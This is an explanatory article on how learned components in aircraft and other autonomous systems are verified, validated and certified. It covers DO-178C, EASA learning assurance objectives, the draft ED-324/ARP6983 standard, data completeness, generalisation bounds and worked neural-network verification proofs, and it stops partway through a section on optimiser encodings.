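# Verification and validation certificates for learning-enabled autonomous systems: what they must contain and who can issue them

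## What a certificate claims, and why learned components are hard to certify

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a vehicle, aircraft, robot or other machine that acts without continuous human control and contains at least one component whose behaviour came from training on data. That component is usually a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training program sets the constants in this calculation (the parameters, or weights) by adjusting them until the outputs match a large collection of examples, so engineers don't choose them individually. Road vehicles use such networks to find pedestrians and lane markings, and aerospace companies have built experimental ones for taxiing and collision avoidance. Somebody normally has to sign a statement about such a machine's safety before it carries passengers or shares a public road.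 Regulators, engineers and mathematicians all call their statements certificates, but they mean different things by the word.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a version of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. The original design comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). In the version Pai analyses, a forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network searches each image for a No Entry sign, which marks an area closed to aircraft. A counting rule confirms a sign if enough of the network's outputs for twelve images are detections. A controller then warns the crew or applies the brakes. Recognising this one kind of sign is a much better defined task than detecting obstacles in general, which is the task of the detector that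 *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* sketches for taxiing aircraft.

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking begins, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. The design calls for detection from 85 metres, which leaves the network a little over one second to find the sign.

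A certificate for this system might assert that it warns the crew before every No Entry sign, that it does so often enough, or only that the manufacturer followed a recognised process in building it. Each claim holds only under certain conditions. Pai's analysis assumes a working, calibrated camera, uncorrupted data and a scene with no other sign or object that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. The last condition is not guaranteed at real airports.

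Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are right for the intended use and surroundings. If engineers test the network on thousands of images and it finds the signs at 85 metres, they have partly verified it. To validate the requirement, they must also show that 85 metres is enough. On a wet surface that halved the deceleration, the aircraft would need about 86 metres to react and stop, so a network that met the requirement would still warn too late.

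The term "validation" can be misleading in machine learning. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines validation data as the examples developers use to tune a model after its first training, and test data as the examples they use to evaluate the result. A developer can therefore "validate" a network without asking whether it was given the right task. Certification is the process in which an assessor examines the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate.

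### Three things called certificates

An approval certificate is a legal permission from a public authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to sell or use a product type under stated conditions. In aviation, it covers an aircraft, engine or propeller type, or a change to one. The authority would judge the sign-detecting network only as part of the aeroplane that carries it. The certificate is for airlines, crews and passengers, who cannot inspect the evidence themselves. If it is wrong, the authority can order changes, narrow the conditions or ground the fleet, but people may already have died.

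A conformity certificate records an assessor's finding that a product or an organisation meets a named standard. Customers and the authority both read it. The authority may accept it as one piece of evidence, but the certificate does not necessarily permit anything by itself. Sometimes an assessor overlooks a departure from the standard and later has to withdraw the certificate. A more difficult case is a product that injures somebody even though it meets every clause and its certificate is correct, because the people who wrote the standard never thought of the hazard.

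Mathematicians use "certificate" differently, to mean a mathematical object that establishes a stated property of a model or controller and that a separate program can check. Anyone who runs the checker can rely on the result without trusting the person who produced it. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, notes that simulations cover only a finite number of encounters between aircraft, so they can't guarantee correct advice in all of them. Julian instead computed bounds on the network's outputs and worked out every way an encounter could unfold, given assumed limits on how the aircraft move. The proof succeeded under those limits for networks that advise either turns or changes of height, but looser limits revealed potentially unsafe encounters. The checker will reject a faulty proof certificate, so the greater danger is one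 that passes the check but assumes aircraft fly more gently than real ones do.

A company can thus truthfully advertise a certified controller when it holds a theorem about a simulated aircraft and no permission to fly.

### How conventional airborne software earns approval

Developers of ordinary aircraft software seek approval by following DO-178C, guidance that the standards bodies RTCA (American) and EUROCAE (European) published in 2011. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware because it wears out, whereas a programming error is either present or absent. Pai explains that DO-178C therefore deliberately omits targets for how often software may fail and relies on a disciplined process to find and correct errors.

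The amount of discipline required depends on what a failure would do. Each piece of software receives a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, illustrate this with a hypothetical runway sign reader that uses the same network in three different systems. If it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, it gets level D. If it can brake the aircraft but a pilot can override it, it gets level C. On an aircraft with no pilot, it would get level B or A.

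The core of the process is traceability. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, sets out the chain for level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code, with links that a reviewer can follow in both directions. Suppose the braking system must brake automatically if the pilot has not responded to a warning within three seconds. A high-level software requirement calls for a timer. A low-level one specifies a counter that increases every 10 milliseconds and triggers at 300. A few lines of code implement the counter, and a test checks that the brakes come on at the right moment. Every requirement can then be traced to code and a test, and every line of code to a requirement that explains its presence. A line without such a requirement is extraneous code, and the assessor records a finding even if the line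 works properly.

Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. At level A they must also show that each individual condition in a decision can change the outcome. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody requested. Someone other than the author then reviews the evidence, with more independence at the higher levels. A test report counts as evidence only if it demonstrates the property for which the applicant cites it.

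### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The first difficulty in certifying a learned component is that its requirements don't fully specify what it must do. Dmitriev and colleagues required their sign reader to work "under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility", recognise signs less than 75 metres away and respond within 500 milliseconds. For the network, they converted the distance into a sign height of between 10 and 30 pixels in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. These requirements are sensible, but none of them specifies which images contain a sign. An image of that size consists of 49,152 colour values, and with the usual 256 steps per value, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out the ones with a sign in them, which is why the engineers trained a network.

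Pai defines correctness formally. Let g be the true function from images to correct answers, and f the network. The network is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. But g is usually unknown, and people can compare the two only on labelled images. Obstacle detection is harder to specify than recognising a No Entry sign, because the sign has a prescribed design, while an obstacle on a taxiway can be a fuel truck or a dropped suitcase.

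A neural network's parameters trace to data, not to requirements. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. (The FAA sponsored the work, which does not represent FAA policy.) Its small network passes 128 pixel values through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to produce a sideways position and a heading angle, using roughly 2,300 parameters in all. Even at this size, an engineer cannot separate the parameters that serve the position requirement from those that serve the heading requirement, because nearly all of them affect both outputs. The rule against extraneous code is hard to apply for the same reason. Paul and colleagues treat the algorithm that the network learned from its training data as the counterpart of low-level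 requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues go further and treat the training images themselves as requirements, which reviewers check for accuracy and consistency. Such work is part of learning assurance, the planned activities on data, training and testing that are meant to show that a model is fit for its safety role.

Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network, but nearly worthless. The program that runs a simple network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply a fixed function at each neuron, so any single photograph executes practically all of it. Full coverage confirms that the arithmetic works, but it does not test the weights, which make the difference between a good network and a useless one.

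Learned components can be hard to certify even when they are deterministic. Zietsman, whose main subject is the documents that govern AI agents, argues that DO-178C breaks down because AI systems are non-deterministic, and points to models that sample their outputs. This describes many language models but fits a sign detector poorly. As Pai notes, a network with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same image every time, right or wrong, so its errors are as systematic as ordinary software bugs. But a programmer can trace a bug to a line and repair it, while the developers of a network expect errors to remain somewhere among the possible inputs and do not know where. Pai therefore expects regulators to require learned components to meet both a level of rigour, as for software, and a numerical limit on failures, as for hardware.

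The break in the old chain is smallest for systems whose failure would do the least harm. Level D relies mainly on testing, along with requirements reviews and an analysis of test coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues show how the read-aloud version of their sign reader could meet those objectives, but they report gaps for the braking and pilotless versions.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. A joint committee is writing that standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026; Zietsman gives December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the proposal was still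 awaiting responses to public comments. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

### Conditions that change, and networks that change

Since nobody can vouch for a network on every conceivable input, a certificate has to name the conditions to which it applies. Engineers call these the operational design domain (ODD): the place, weather, speed, traffic and so on in which the system is designed to operate. For the braking system the ODD might include taxiing at up to 30 knots, in daylight, with clear visibility. Writing it in words is the easy part. The network receives pixels, and "clear visibility" does not mark out a definite set of images. It is also necessary to know how often each condition occurs, and Pai's definition of failure probability shows why:

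P(wrong answer) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. The term 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in service. Training determines the first term, while the second depends on the operating environment. If difficult images become more common, the failure rate rises even though the network's parameters haven't changed. A change in the pattern of inputs between development and service is called distribution shift. It can happen outside the ODD or entirely within it, for instance when an airline moves its aircraft to an airport with older, dirtier signs.

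Paul and colleagues report figures showing how abrupt the effect can be. Separate networks were trained for different conditions, plus one for all conditions together, using simulated images from a single runway. The numbers below are errors on test images (mean squared error, combined over position and heading), so lower is better.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
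| Afternoon | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Night | 69.61 | 71.08 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All conditions | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

A team with only afternoon images would have measured an error of 3.27 without knowing that the error was 21 times as large after dark. The team couldn't have guessed this from the other changes in lighting, since morning and overcast skies made hardly any difference. Training on images from all conditions helps a good deal, but the error at night is still at least four times that in any other condition. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that accuracy on a test set inspires too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. A fielded system will probably meet situations that are new to it, and it still has to act in them.

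Engineers can search for conditions that make a learned component fail. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated search, run in a flight simulator, on an experimental Boeing system that follows the runway centreline. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway, and retraining eliminated several of these failures. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence that none exist.

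All of these examples involve a frozen model, whose parameters do not change in use. New versions arrive only as controlled updates, which engineers can test before installing. In online learning, the parameters change while the system operates. Machine-learning researchers, including Agogino and colleagues, also use "online" for any training that takes examples one after another, even in a laboratory. Certification research has mostly kept to frozen models, because after even one update in operation, the system no longer runs the model that assessors tested. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), for example, covers only networks that developers train beforehand and do not retrain in operation.

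### What a certificate has to answer

The goals of verification and validation for a learning-enabled system come down to five questions.

1. Does the system perform its intended function? Paul and colleagues divide this in two, using a scheme that the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards cannot cover. "Intent" means that the written description of the behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want, which is validation. "Correctness" means that the product matches the description under foreseeable conditions, which is verification.

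2. Does it do anything harmful that nobody asked for? An unnecessary emergency stop on a busy taxiway is a hazard too. The scheme's third property, "Innocuity", requires that any part of the product which the intended behaviour does not need has no unacceptable impact. Since engineers cannot separate a network into needed and unneeded parts, Paul and colleagues list the ways in which the component could contribute to an accident and demand a countermeasure for each. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

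3. Where are its limits? An answer needs the ODD and also the measured performance across it. An average over all conditions would have hidden the night column.

4. What happens beyond the limits? In the runway alignment design, a filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the flight management system announces a failure if the estimates from three cameras disagree for ten cycles in a row. The filter carries a risk of its own, because an aircraft whose images it blocks gets no steering data from that camera. In Pai's braking example the fallback is a pilot who is watching for the signs anyway. A pilotless aircraft needs something else.

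5. How long do the answers stay true? Airports replace signs, mechanics fit new cameras and manufacturers retrain networks. Paul and colleagues describe their own method as primarily a design-time technique, so it leaves this question largely open. Unless a certificate states which changes require a fresh assessment, it vouches for the aircraft only as it was on the day of signature.

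## Evidence from how the system was developed

An assessor who approves an aircraft's software sees very little of it running and judges it mostly from records: plans, requirements, review notes, test results and the links between them. The reasoning is that each activity in a disciplined process catches some kind of mistake, so a team that carries out all of them should leave fewer mistakes behind. The records also let an outsider check the work and help investigators find the cause if the product later fails. They do not prove that the product is right, because a careful team can still build the wrong thing.

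Aviation has developed this kind of evidence in great detail. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces the chain of documents for a large aeroplane. The European certification specification refers to ARP4754A and ARP4761, which cover the design of aircraft functions and the assessment of their safety. These lead to DO-178C for software, DO-254 for electronic hardware and DO-160G for environmental tests. The documents were meant to suit any technology, but they were written before machine learning had matured.

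EASA's response was learning assurance, which shifts part of the scrutiny from code to data and training. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample of data performs adequately on new operational data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote the definition EASA has since adopted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Learning assurance must show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". It must also show sufficient generalisation (the network works on unseen inputs of the same kind) and robustness (small disturbances to the input don't disrupt it).

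The errors in this definition are errors in the learning process, such as mislabelled images or a missing weather condition. A network produced by a faultless process can still get some images wrong, and the definition allows for this because it refers to a level of performance.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to code, and the right arm runs up from tests of small units to tests of the whole system, with each level of testing matched to a level of requirements. Learning adds a second V, making a W, but sources differ on what each V covers. Bezzecchi and colleagues put system design and verification in one V, and data management, training and validation in the other. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which concerns a chip design for running neural networks, describes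 the version in the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, where the first V covers designing and validating the model and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the target hardware. Both versions include much the same activities, which the aircraft braking system that Pai analysed can illustrate.

The team first establishes what the network must do and under what conditions. The aircraft's safety assessment determines the assurance level, and the system designers give the team a task, a required level of performance and an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes deriving the network's ODD from a concept of operations, a description of the conditions in which the whole system will work, and a breakdown of the system's functions. The certifier receives a list of requirements and a table of permitted ranges for conditions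 such as taxiing speed and light level. Reviewers can compare this table with the one for the whole system. If the airline intends to taxi at night but the network's ODD ends at dusk, they can find the mismatch before the team collects any images.

The team then collects images, and people label them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's data objectives (DM-07 and DM-08) require applicants to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and to verify the data against those definitions. The record for each image lists the camera, airport, date, labeller and labelling instructions. Vague instructions are a typical defect. If two people independently label the same sample, one may mark a sign half hidden behind a parked truck while the other leaves it out. A network trained on both sets of labels has no consistent rule to learn, and its test score on such images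 means little.

Developers can save labour by having another AI program propose the labels. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation directors that an AI tool of this sort may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. On that principle, an automatic labeller needs qualification unless people check all of its labels.

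A data set must be complete and representative as well as correct. It is complete if it covers every condition in the ODD, and representative if the conditions appear in roughly the proportions that the aircraft will meet. Suppose the team distinguishes four light levels, three kinds of weather, five bands of distance and four states of the sign (clean, dirty, faded and partly hidden), which makes 240 combinations. A set of 12,000 images would have an average of 50 for each, but photographs from a real airport will mostly show clean signs on dry days. The record for this step is a table of the number of images for each combination, which would show, for example, if there were none of faded signs in rain at dusk.

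The two properties also conflict, because a representative set contains few examples of rare conditions, while a complete one needs enough of each to learn from and to test. One solution is to add examples of rare conditions to the training data and report test results separately for each condition, along with how often it occurs. A European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), studied practical methods for checking both properties. Even with a good method, people choose the categories, so if nobody thought of signs with a low sun behind them, the table will look complete even though it has no cell for them.

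Training leaves a record of the network's architecture, the data version, the settings, the random starting values and the software libraries. An auditor can use it to confirm that the model on the aircraft is the one the team tested, and not, for example, a version that an engineer retrained on a later data set and delivered by mistake. The record does not show why any particular weight has its value. Under EASA's approach, applicants must qualify the training environment only if they want credit for it as evidence (LM-03), and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible. They can instead treat the training program as untrusted and concentrate on checking the trained model.

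The team therefore verifies the trained model on data it kept separate. EASA's objectives call for suitable performance measures and tests against them on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05). The record consists of test results, preferably broken down by condition, along with robustness tests and some analysis of what drives the network's outputs. For example, a heatmap marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It may show that the network responds to the grass verge behind a sign, because most of the training photographs with signs also contained grass.

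Objective LM-04 goes further and asks for a numerical bound on generalisation. A textbook result called Hoeffding's inequality shows what this involves. If a team tests a finished network on n independent images, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The formula fails if the images also influenced training, because training picks out a network that happens to do well on them. To use training images, the team must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ), where N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. If each of the roughly 2,300 parameters in the runway alignment network occupies 32 bits, N is 2^73,600, and 10,000 training images give a margin of 160 percentage points, which is worthless because an error rate can't exceed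 100%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 255 million images.

Researchers have tighter bounds than this crude one, but the comparison explains why certifiers care so much about independence between data sets. Splitting the frames of one video between training and testing often destroys that independence, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the network is in effect tested on images it was trained on. Both versions of the formula also assume that the images come from the same mix of conditions as the aircraft will meet, so the applicant still needs the evidence that the data are representative.

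Developers next convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's onboard computer, which is smaller than the ones used for training. This often means storing numbers less precisely, for instance as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If the outputs of one layer range from −50 to 50, neighbouring values are then about 0.4 apart, and a distant sign that changes an output by 0.1 may be lost in rounding. EASA expects the applicant to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06).

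Much of this work is familiar to avionics engineers. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* proposes training the model at system level, then passing it to the ordinary software process. The model consists of simple arithmetic, so its description can serve directly as the low-level requirements from which programmers write source code. If the model runs on a specialised chip, the compiler must verifiably preserve the model's meaning. The designers of the Versatile Tensor Accelerator therefore developed its compiler with DO-178C and DO-254 in mind.

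The team then repeats its tests with the converted model on the actual hardware, recording the differences in output for each image and the time each image takes. The timings can show whether the hardware is too slow. The distance at which the braking system should detect a sign is about 19 metres longer than the distance it needs for stopping. If the processor handled five images a second, the twelve images for the counting rule would take 2.4 seconds, and the aircraft would cover 37 metres in that time. The warning would then come too late even if every answer were correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a later change of hardware requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must meet again.

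Finally, engineers integrate the network with the camera, the counting rule, the warnings and the brakes, and test the complete system against the system requirements. They might discover that the aircraft's camera sits behind a heated window that slightly blurs distant signs, while the training photographs were taken without a window. The test reports are the last of the records linking the original requirements to the installed system.

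### What the authorities and committees have put on paper

None of the main aviation documents on learning assurance was final at the start of October 2026. EASA's proposed rules, its concept paper and the industry standard differ in scope and legal weight.

| | NPA 2025-07 | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | ED-324/ARP6983, issue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Proposed EASA specifications | EASA guidance | Industry standard |
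| Techniques | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Offline supervised learning |
| Reach | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 | Up to design assurance level C |
| Status | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA's AI levels, which are separate from the design assurance level, describe how work is divided between the machine and people. At Level 1 the system assists a person. At Level 2 it may decide or act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A braking system that only warned the pilot would be at Level 1. If it could also brake while the pilot supervised, it would probably be at Level 2, and on an aircraft without a pilot it would be at Level 3.

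EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to EASA statements quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also need to trace the data, keep the data sets independent, control labelling quality, define measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow learning during operation.

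The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority. Level 2 does give them some, under supervision. The association also considers systems unsuitable for such uses if nobody can follow their inputs and reasoning. EASA is less strict and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when full insight into a model's logic isn't achievable.

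EASA uses the concept paper to try out requirements before proposing them as rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and contains most of the objectives described above. Applicants can use it to prepare for an approval, but EASA states that the information in it does not guarantee one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* calls how to achieve the objectives an open question, because EASA does not specify tools or processes. Two companies could therefore meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

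Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) announced on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also explores Level 3 operations in which the responsible person is at a remote site or not present at all. Reinforcement learning fits awkwardly into the W-shaped process because the training data does not exist beforehand. The system generates the data by acting, usually in a simulator, so whether the data is representative depends partly on the simulator instead of entirely on a set of photographs.

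ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give applicants a recognised way to comply with such rules. The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the draft as of August 2025. The draft centres on the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat it as a single entity. For the braking system, it would include the code that crops and scales each camera image. The new objectives apply to the constituent, and conventional standards apply to the rest of the system. The more a failure would affect safety, the more objectives applicants must meet and the more records they must produce.

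The committee limited the first issue to models trained offline on labelled examples, and excluded information security and human factors. The NASA recommendations by Agogino and colleagues likewise concern only networks trained offline. An applicant cannot use the standard if the safety assessment demands more than level C. EASA has set the same limit for initial applications, and Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA won't accept a lower level for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. A braking system that the pilot can override would fall within the limit, but the pilotless version and the level A runway alignment system would exceed it.

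The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which applied an interim draft to an object detector, gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and a later target of June 2026 has also passed. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026. The committee had planned to deliver the worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but they are now due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. EASA's guidance is therefore further along than the standard that would help applicants follow it.

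In the United States, the FAA has started from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network, at level D, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the white paper that opened the discussion. The paper covered the network's design, intended use and ODD, the origin of the training data, the training procedure, and test results against the requirements. This is roughly the material the W would produce, although the project had no official W to follow.

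### Road vehicles and industrial machinery

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for the car industry in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue more quickly than a full standard. The clauses, as listed in slides by the safety consultancy exida (2025), overlap heavily with the aviation process: safety requirements for the AI system, data, choice of technology, verification and validation, safety analysis, and confidence in the development tools. Other clauses cover measures during operation and the argument that ties the evidence together. A sample of the draft from ISO includes a reference life cycle and a section on iterative development, which suits teams that expect to repeat the data and training steps many times.

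The counterpart for industry in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It surveys risks and techniques but contains no requirements, so nobody can claim conformity with it. In its slides, exida describes what appears to be the same report and expects the next version of IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, to turn its contents into requirements. ISO and IEC have also begun a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

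### Does the process make the product safer?

Direct evidence would come from comparing the failure rates of similar networks built with and without learning assurance. No such comparison appears to exist. The standards are unfinished and very few networks have entered service under them, so there is little data on their failure rates.

Some indirect evidence supports individual steps. A completeness check would have exposed the lack of night images that caused the worst errors Paul and colleagues report, and training on all conditions removed more than three quarters of the error at night. This shows that at least one step can catch a defect with a large effect, although the images were simulated and showed a single runway. It doesn't show how often real teams make this mistake or how often their reviewers notice it. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by planting known defects in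 a data set (wrong labels, duplicated frames, an absent condition) and giving it to several teams to review.

Defenders of process evidence can reply that aviation never had such experiments for conventional software either, and the results have been excellent. Airliners have relied on software in their flight controls since the 1980s, and investigators have hardly ever blamed a fatal crash on a coding error in software developed to the highest level. Defenders would argue that if disciplined development worked for conventional software without a controlled trial, it deserves some trust for learning-enabled systems.

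Airliners have an impressive safety record, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the software development process. They also have redundant computers, trained pilots, experienced manufacturers and a system for reporting and correcting faults. No comparable fleet has flown with carelessly written software. DO-178C also does not require applicants to measure whether level A work produces fewer failures than level C work.

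Checking a product against its requirements protects well against coding errors but much less against bad requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. This limitation matters more for learned components because the training data has to fill in what the written requirements leave out. More of the risk therefore lies in specifying what the system should do, which is where conventional software has had its worst failures.

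After fixing a bug in ordinary code, a programmer can use the links to the requirements to see which tests to repeat. When testers find that a neural network misses faded signs, the team adds pictures of faded signs to the training data and trains again. Nearly all the weights change, and the new network may fail on images that the old one got right. The team therefore has to measure everything again after each correction, because fixing errors one at a time doesn't reliably improve a network as it does a program.

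This also affects the meaning of "correct". The committee's slides state that a deployed model, like any other software, is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and of accepting some errors. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model reaches its threshold. A sign detector with a permitted error rate of 1% would be correct in this sense even if it missed one sign in a hundred. For such a component, the development records mainly show that the 1% was measured properly, with correct labels and independent test images, and that the model on the aircraft is the one the team tested. Whether 1% is low enough is a question for the safety assessment.

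Aviation's experience therefore applies almost fully to the later part of the W, where engineers turn a frozen model into code, run it on qualified hardware and keep track of versions. They have done this with other algorithms for decades, and they can check the converted network against an exact reference. The experience applies much less to data and training, where the methods are new and the reference is a sample. The limit at level C is consistent with this. It lets manufacturers gather experience where a failure would do moderate harm, but it leaves the makers of pilotless aircraft, who need levels A and B, without an agreed process.

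## Mathematical proofs about networks and controllers

A test on 10,000 images gives results for 10,000 images, and engineers need statistics to say anything about the rest. A proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. Neural network verification is the search for such proofs. It starts from a network N, a set of inputs X and a property P, and asks whether this statement is true:

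for every x in X, the output N(x) satisfies P

For a collision-avoidance network, X could contain every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and P could require the network to advise a turn. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether every input in X produces an output that satisfies P. It either proves that every input does, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates P), or runs out of time. Verifying one property of one component is a much narrower task than showing that a system meets its requirements.

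### A proof small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

Many networks apply a fixed function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) at each neuron. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The claim is that f(x) is at least 0.25 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. Tests at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which support the claim but don't prove it, because infinitely many values in between remain untested.

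The simplest method of proof follows the whole range of x through the network:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
- 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2.
- f(x) therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

These interval bounds are correct, but they don't prove the claim because 0.2 is less than 0.25. They are too loose because they combine the first term's lowest value, at x = 0.4, with the second term's highest value, at x = 0.6, and no single x produces both.

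Splitting the range at 0.5 and repeating the calculation on each piece solves the problem:

| Piece | ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | Lower bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both lower bounds exceed 0.25 and the two pieces cover the whole range, so the claim is true. The split and its bounds are the proof certificate. A checker only has to confirm that the pieces leave no gap, recalculate the bounds and compare them with 0.25. It doesn't have to repeat the verifier's search for a good split, which takes most of the effort in a large network. If a faulty verifier had skipped the values between 0.5 and 0.51, the checker would reject the certificate.

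A false claim is even easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. For example, f(0.4) = 0.4, so f(x) is not always at least 0.45.

### From Reluplex to bound propagation

The split at 0.5 works well because 2x − 1 changes sign there. A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes every neuron as active or inactive, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard software solves those quickly. A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time, which it could in principle do by trying every combination of active and inactive neurons. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks and simple properties. The running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

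In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues made the approach practical for a real application, the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible instructions. The 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive states. Reluplex avoided most of them by solving the linear part first and splitting a neuron only when its values kept violating the ReLU rule. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original run times still ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

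Another approach is to hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, gives the usual encoding. For a neuron with input z and output v, it adds a switch t that is either 0 or 1, and a very large constant M:

v ≥ z,  v ≤ z + Mt,  v ≥ 0,  v ≤ M(1 − t)

These constraints force v = z when t = 0, which means the neuron is active, and v = 0 when t = 1. The optimiser then searches over the values of t for the network's neurons.

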